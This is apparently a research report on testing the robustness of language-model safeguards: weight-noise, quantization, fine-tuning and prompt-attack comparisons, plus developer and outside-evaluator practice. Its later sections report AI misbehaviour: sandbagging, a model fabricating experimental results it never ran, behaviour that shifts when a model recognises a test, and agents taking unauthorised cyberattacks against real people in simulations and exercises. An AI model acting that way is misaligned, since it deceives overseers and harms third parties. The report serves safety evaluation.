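Both models average 82.5%. Model A is safer up to a perturbation strength of 0.003 and then collapses, while Model B declines steadily. An evaluator who tested only one strength would prefer A at 0.002 and B at 0.004.

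### A worked example for an 8-billion-parameter model

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how firmly an open-weight chat model refuses harmful requests. The unchanged model gives harmful replies to 2% of such requests and scores 60% on MMLU-Pro. About 7 billion of its 8 billion weights are in the matrices inside its layers, and these weights have a typical size of 0.02. The results below are invented.

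1. **Fix the rules in advance.** The evaluator decides to perturb only the 7 billion matrix weights, with layer-normalised noise, and to count a noisy model only if it scores at least 54% on MMLU-Pro. The evaluator also divides 400 harmful requests into 100 for a pilot, 200 for the main test and 100 for confirmation.
2. **Run a pilot.** With five draws at each strength, the evaluator tries α = 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.40. Most of the models miss the 54% limit at 0.20, and all are incoherent by 0.35. The main test therefore stops at 0.20.
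3. **Draw 50 noisy models at each of four strengths.** Saving the random seeds makes it possible to recreate any of the 200 models later. They produce 40,000 replies to harmful requests, and a judge checks these for useful harmful content instead of refusal phrases. Measuring general ability with 560 questions per model takes another 112,000 answers, so the utility budget accounts for most of the replies.
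4. **Report the whole curve.** The averages and worst cases include only the models that stay within the budget.

| α | Equivalent σ | Length | Models within budget | Average rate of harmful replies | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 84 | 50 of 50 | 2% | 4% |
| 0.10 | 0.002 | 167 | 50 of 50 | 3% | 6% |
| 0.15 | 0.003 | 251 | 46 of 50 | 6% | 31% |
| 0.20 | 0.004 | 335 | 9 of 50 | 12% | 38% |

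The worst model's rate at α = 0.10 could be due to chance. If all 50 models had a true rate of 3%, the worst of them would typically show a rate of nearly 6% on 200 requests. Chance can't explain the 31% at α = 0.15. The last row is hard to compare with the others because the nine models that passed are an unusual selection.

5. **Retest the worst model.** On the 100 requests held back for confirmation, the model with the 31% rate gives harmful replies to 29. The evaluator concludes that moderate noise usually leaves refusal in place but occasionally breaks it without much loss of ability.
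6. **Test rounding and fine-tuning separately.** The evaluator rounds the model to 8 and 4 bits and records the group size. For fine-tuning, the evaluator tries 40 combinations of learning rate, steps and data under the same utility budget, and measures how far each run moves the weights.

Suppose an evaluator tries 40 fine-tuning configurations, and the fastest one to break refusal takes 300 steps. The evaluator should report both numbers, along with that run's learning rate and the distance the weights moved. The evaluator should not claim that the model withstands 299 steps, because an untested configuration might need only 50.

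## Do perturbation tests predict the results of other robustness tests?

Some perturbation tests predict how well prompt attacks will work, but most of the evidence comes from versions of a single model. When Che and colleagues attacked 65 unlearned models, mild tampering such as pruning tended to succeed on the same models as prompt attacks. Fine-tuning on the forgotten subject nearly always recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt. Such predictions matter mainly for closed models, whose users usually can't change the weights. Anyone can tamper with an open-weight model, so a failure under tampering is a problem even if it doesn't predict how the model responds to prompt attacks.

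### Eleven attacks on 65 models

For each model, Che and colleagues recorded how much each of their five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio. Every attack had to be universal, using the same added text or the same change to the model for all the questions. A prompt tailored to one question can steer a model to the right answer even if the model lacks the knowledge, so higher accuracy under a universal attack is better evidence that the knowledge is still there.

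Across the 65 models, the results of the prompt attacks were strongly correlated, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97 for every pair. Correlations involving tampering were more varied and generally weaker. Even so, four kinds of tampering tended to succeed on the same models as the prompt attacks: perturbing the input embeddings, perturbing the activations of an inner layer, pruning, and fine-tuning on encyclopedia text. The results of fine-tuning on biology papers followed a different pattern from the rest.

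Che and colleagues then used principal component analysis to look for shared patterns behind the 11 sets of results. Three patterns explained 89% of the variation. If the attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, three would have explained only about 27% (3/11). The researchers take this as a sign that different attacks exploit related weaknesses.

The 89% is weaker evidence than it looks, because some attacks vary much more than others. The paper describes centring the gains but not rescaling them, so the attacks with the most variable gains dominate the analysis. Suppose that the gains from three attacks have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across the models, the gains from the other eight have one of 3 points, and no two attacks are correlated. The three variable attacks alone would then explain

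(3 × 15²) / (3 × 15² + 8 × 3²) = 675 / 747 ≈ 90%

of the variation. The high correlations among the prompt attacks are better evidence of a shared weakness, but they concern only prompts.

### Why the correlations may be too high

Most of the models are snapshots from eight training runs, one for each unlearning method. Later snapshots have lost more knowledge than early ones, so every attack has more to restore. Suppose one attack always restores 10% of the lost accuracy and a second always restores 90%, by unrelated means. A model that has lost 5 points gains 0.5 points from the first attack and 4.5 from the second, while a model that has lost 40 points gains 4 and 36. The two gains are perfectly correlated across models, but only because both depend on how much each model had lost.

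Che and colleagues gave more weight to models with higher unlearning scores, which reduces the influence of early snapshots but doesn't eliminate the problem. Comparing the share of lost accuracy that each attack restores would be a fairer test. Still, the problem can't explain the whole pattern, because it should have affected fine-tuning on biology papers just as much, and the results of that fine-tuning did not reliably track those of prompt attacks.

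All 65 models also descend from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and snapshots from the same run resemble each other, so the number of independent cases is probably closer to eight than to 65. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the models aren't independent, and they don't use their p-values as formal tests.

### A secret attack and a different set of questions

A harder test used an undisclosed prompt attack from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Of the co-authors, only those affiliated with AISI knew how it worked. The results of pruning and of fine-tuning on encyclopedia text still correlated with the attack's success, though less strongly than with the success of the ordinary prompt attacks.

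The researchers also tested the models on a separate set of biology questions from AISI. Scores on this test correlated at 0.64 with scores on WMDP-Bio. After the researchers subtracted what WMDP-Bio alone could predict, most tampering results were only weakly related to the AISI scores, with pruning and encyclopedia fine-tuning again the exceptions. A tampering result on one set of questions may therefore be a poor guide to results on another, even within the same subject. Measures of refusal are also only loosely related. Hossain and colleagues found that when tampering raised a model's StrongREJECT score, its scores on three other tests of harmful replies tended to rise too, with correlations of only 0.54 to 0.71.

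### Fine-tuning as a cautious estimate

Che and colleagues propose using fine-tuning on biology papers to set a rough upper limit on how well prompt attacks would work. They tried LoRA and full fine-tuning and took the better attack for each model. It did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as AISI's secret attack on 60.

One argument for fine-tuning tests is that prompt tests can only underestimate a model's worst behaviour, while an evaluator deciding whether a model is safe would usually prefer to overestimate it. If fine-tuning nearly always recovers at least as much as prompts do, its result can serve as a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might achieve.

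For perturbed embeddings, this idea has a mathematical basis. An evaluator who perturbs embeddings can choose any numbers at all, including those of a real token. With h as the harmfulness of the reply,

max of h over prompts of k tokens ≤ max of h over all lists of k embeddings.

In practice, a search may not find the maximum on the right side of the inequality. Che and colleagues also limited the length of the perturbation, so it may not have been able to reproduce the effects of some real prompts. No such inequality holds for fine-tuning, because a change to the weights is not a more general kind of prompt. The 64 out of 65 result is therefore an observed pattern, and it did not hold for the original Llama model, which was outside the sample. On that model, the best prompt attack raised accuracy more than the best tampering did.

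How far we can generalise depends on the number of independent cases. If all 65 models were independent, 64 successes would imply, with 95% confidence, that fine-tuning matches or exceeds prompts on at least 93% of similar models. If each unlearning method counted as one case, that lower bound would be only 69%, even if all eight methods were successes.

A cautious estimate can also be too high to be useful. Assuming that every model would regain all its knowledge would rarely be too optimistic, but it wouldn't help an evaluator tell a safer model from a more dangerous one. Fine-tuning gives nearly this result for most unlearning methods. Tampering results can also rank models in the wrong order for prompt attacks. The best tampering recovered more knowledge from the model unlearned with representation rerouting than from the RMU model, but the best prompt attack recovered more from the RMU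 model. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning are better candidates for ranking closed models, and fine-tuning on the subject itself is better suited to setting a cautious limit.

### Predicting the best prompt attack

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering results would help an evaluator who has tried only a few attacks predict how much the most successful prompt attack would recover. They fitted a linear formula to the results of up to a few attacks at a time, leaving out all the models from one unlearning method, and then tested the formula on the models they had left out.

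The best formula using four attacks as predictors scored 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when tampering attacks were also allowed. These figures are correlations according to the text, but the accompanying graph plots R², the share of the variation that a formula explains. If they are correlations, the formulas explain only 59% and 69% of the variation.

Part of the improvement may come from having more combinations to choose from. With one prompt attack held out, the evaluator can pick four predictors from the other five in 5 ways. Adding six kinds of tampering raises that to 330. The best of 330 formulas will probably beat the best of 5 even if tampering contributes nothing, and it can't do worse, because the 330 include the original 5. The paper also reports that each of the five best sets of three predictors contained at least one kind of tampering, but more than 90% of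 all possible sets of three do.

Che and colleagues suspect that their experiment underestimates how useful tampering is for predicting the results of new attacks. The two most effective prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, use similar automated searches, and their results had a correlation of 0.88. When the researchers held one out, the other could largely predict its results, whereas a new kind of attack might resemble neither. Their suspicion is reasonable, but only tests against new kinds of attack can settle it. Tampering results didn't consistently improve forecasts of the average prompt attack, which other prompt attacks predicted best.

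### The evidence on refusal

The researchers repeated the comparison for refusal with nine published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight had some form of refusal training, and one had been modified to comply with any request. Fine-tuning matched or exceeded the best prompt attack on the eight with refusal training but not on the compliant one.

There was no clear correlation between the models' results under tampering and their results under the five prompt attacks. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 before we can confidently distinguish it from zero, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. Three patterns explained 96% of the variation, but this is unsurprising in such a small sample.

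Haize Labs, a company that tests AI models, supplied a stronger attack called Cascade, which pursues a request over several turns of conversation. Tampering results correlated well with Cascade's success but generally did not exceed it. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate only for prompt attacks up to a certain strength. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the tampered models had to answer in a single turn. Combining tampering with a longer conversation might have produced a higher estimate.

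### What each test costs

Che and colleagues measured the computation used to develop each attack by counting forward and backward passes. A forward pass runs text through the model, and a backward pass calculates how the weights or inputs should change.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| PAIR, in which a second model revises the prompt | 1,920 | 0 |
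| BEAST, a search guided by how natural the text is | 630 | 0 |
| Handwritten prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 600 | 600 |
| Perturbed activations | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Each kind of fine-tuning | 1–16 | 1–16 |

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the most compute-intensive GCG search is equivalent to 25,700 forward passes, an activation attack to 1,800, and a fine-tuning run to at most 48. Runs of 50 steps would raise the last figure to 150. The comparison is rough, because the texts differed in length and each fine-tuning pass processed 8 to 64 of them at once. It also leaves out the search for good settings. Trying 40 fine-tuning configurations, as Hossain and colleagues did for each attack, would take the equivalent of up to 1,920 forward passes even at 16 steps each, about as many as one activation attack.

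The next table compares the main kinds of test. Passing one doesn't remove the need to run the others, because models that withstand random noise or rounding may still fail after brief fine-tuning.

| Test | Access needed | Relative cost | What a failure shows | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt red-teaming | Ability to send prompts; GCG and AutoPrompt also need gradients | From one handwritten prompt to about 25,600 forward passes | The model can fail this way in use | None of the prompts tried worked |
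| Random weight noise | Weights | No training, but a full set of test questions for every draw | The behaviour is fragile, or the ordinary score understated an ability | Most random changes of that size do no harm; deliberate ones still might |
| Activation perturbation | Activations while the model runs | Low for random noise; 600 forward and 600 backward passes for an optimised attack | A weak point at that layer, though no prompt may ever reach it | The search found no weak point at the layers tested |
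| Quantization | Weights, or a rounded copy | One rounding and one set of test questions | The rounded model is unsafe, or the knowledge was still in the weights | The behaviour survives that method of rounding |
| Relearning | Weights or a fine-tuning service | 1–16 forward and backward passes per run, for every configuration | People who can train the model can restore the knowledge; very fast recovery suggests that it was never removed | None of the configurations tried restored it |
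| Mathematical guarantee | Weights | Very high, with 100,000 noisy samples in Chen and colleagues' estimate | Nothing definite, since a robust model may lack a guarantee | No change up to a given length breaks the smoothed model, but that length is tiny so far |

Someone without a model's weights has to develop gradient-based prompt attacks on another model and hope that they transfer.

### What developers do before release

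For open-weight models, the most relevant test is to tamper with the model in ways that users could. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines Lab did it with Inkling. Neither company needed to show that the results of tampering tests predict the results of prompt attacks.

The developer of a closed model can often test a version that never had the safeguards instead of tampering with the released one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a "helpful-only" version, which a developer can use to measure dangerous abilities without interference from refusals. Testing it serves much the same purpose as removing refusal by fine-tuning, and gives some idea of what a thief could obtain from stolen weights. The two released models have identical weights and differ only in the safeguards around them, such as classifiers that block certain requests.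 Changing the weights doesn't test those outer safeguards, so it tests only part of what protects the public from misuse of a closed model.

A helpful-only model could still sandbag. Anthropic checked for this with what it calls a lightweight black-box audit. A grading model read 500 transcripts of the helpful-only model on chemical and biological tests and 300 of Mythos 5.1 on cybersecurity tests, and scored none above 1 out of 10 for signs of sandbagging. The audit used no noise or fine-tuning, so it could catch only sandbagging that was visible in the transcripts.

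Anthropic also examined the model's activations with a tool that translates them into ordinary language. In one case, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote that one strategy for a computer game had won decisively "in my runs", although it could not run the game. The tool's description of its activations included the phrase "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". This method reads activations without changing them, so it can suggest what a model represents but not how the model would behave without that representation.

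Steering can test whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of findings about Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of this recognition. The steered model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Its rates of misaligned behaviour stayed below those of two earlier, unsteered Claude models. The extra cooperation may mean that the model behaves better when it recognises a test, or it may be a side effect of steering, since steering vectors made for other purposes can also weaken refusal. Steering with random vectors of the same length would help to separate the two explanations.

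The question has become more pressing as models recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's tools found internal signs that test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises the company for giving almost no estimate of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Steering is one way to estimate this.

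### What outside evaluators can do without the weights

Outside evaluators depend on the model versions a developer gives them. Anthropic gives external testers versions of a model with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports tests of an OpenAI model before its public release, with the cybersecurity classifiers switched off. In simulated exercises, the model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Switching off a classifier leaves the weights unchanged, but it shows what the model attempts without that safeguard.

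Such tests need strict containment. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise in which models had open internet access and some safety filters were off. In 10 of 122 runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Evaluators who deliberately weaken a model's refusals should expect at least as much risk. AISI's later test of GPT-6 Astra simulated every action, so the model couldn't do real damage.

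If a developer sells fine-tuning, outsiders can also run relearning tests and fine-tune the model on harmless data, within the developer's limits on data and training. They can't add noise to the weights or steer activations unless the developer does it for them. A developer could run a noise test on request, using a noise scale and random seeds chosen by the evaluator, and return the model's replies. The evaluator would have to trust that the developer ran the test as agreed.

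Permission to train a model can affect how well testers detect sandbagging, as an experiment by Taylor and colleagues illustrates. One team produced five models, some password-locked, and a second team tried to identify which were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours with prompts, transcripts and activation readings, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly. With 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

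Training restored hidden ability much more reliably than it showed whether a model had been hiding it. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task brought every sandbagging model back to full performance on that task, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. Training on other tasks, where the models weren't underperforming, did not restore performance. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples of the task before measuring dangerous abilities. They caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals.

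Institutes can also lose access to models. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released the model without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that AISI would not be able to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Without a special arrangement, an institute can test a closed model only after release and only as customers receive it, with the classifiers on and no access to the weights.
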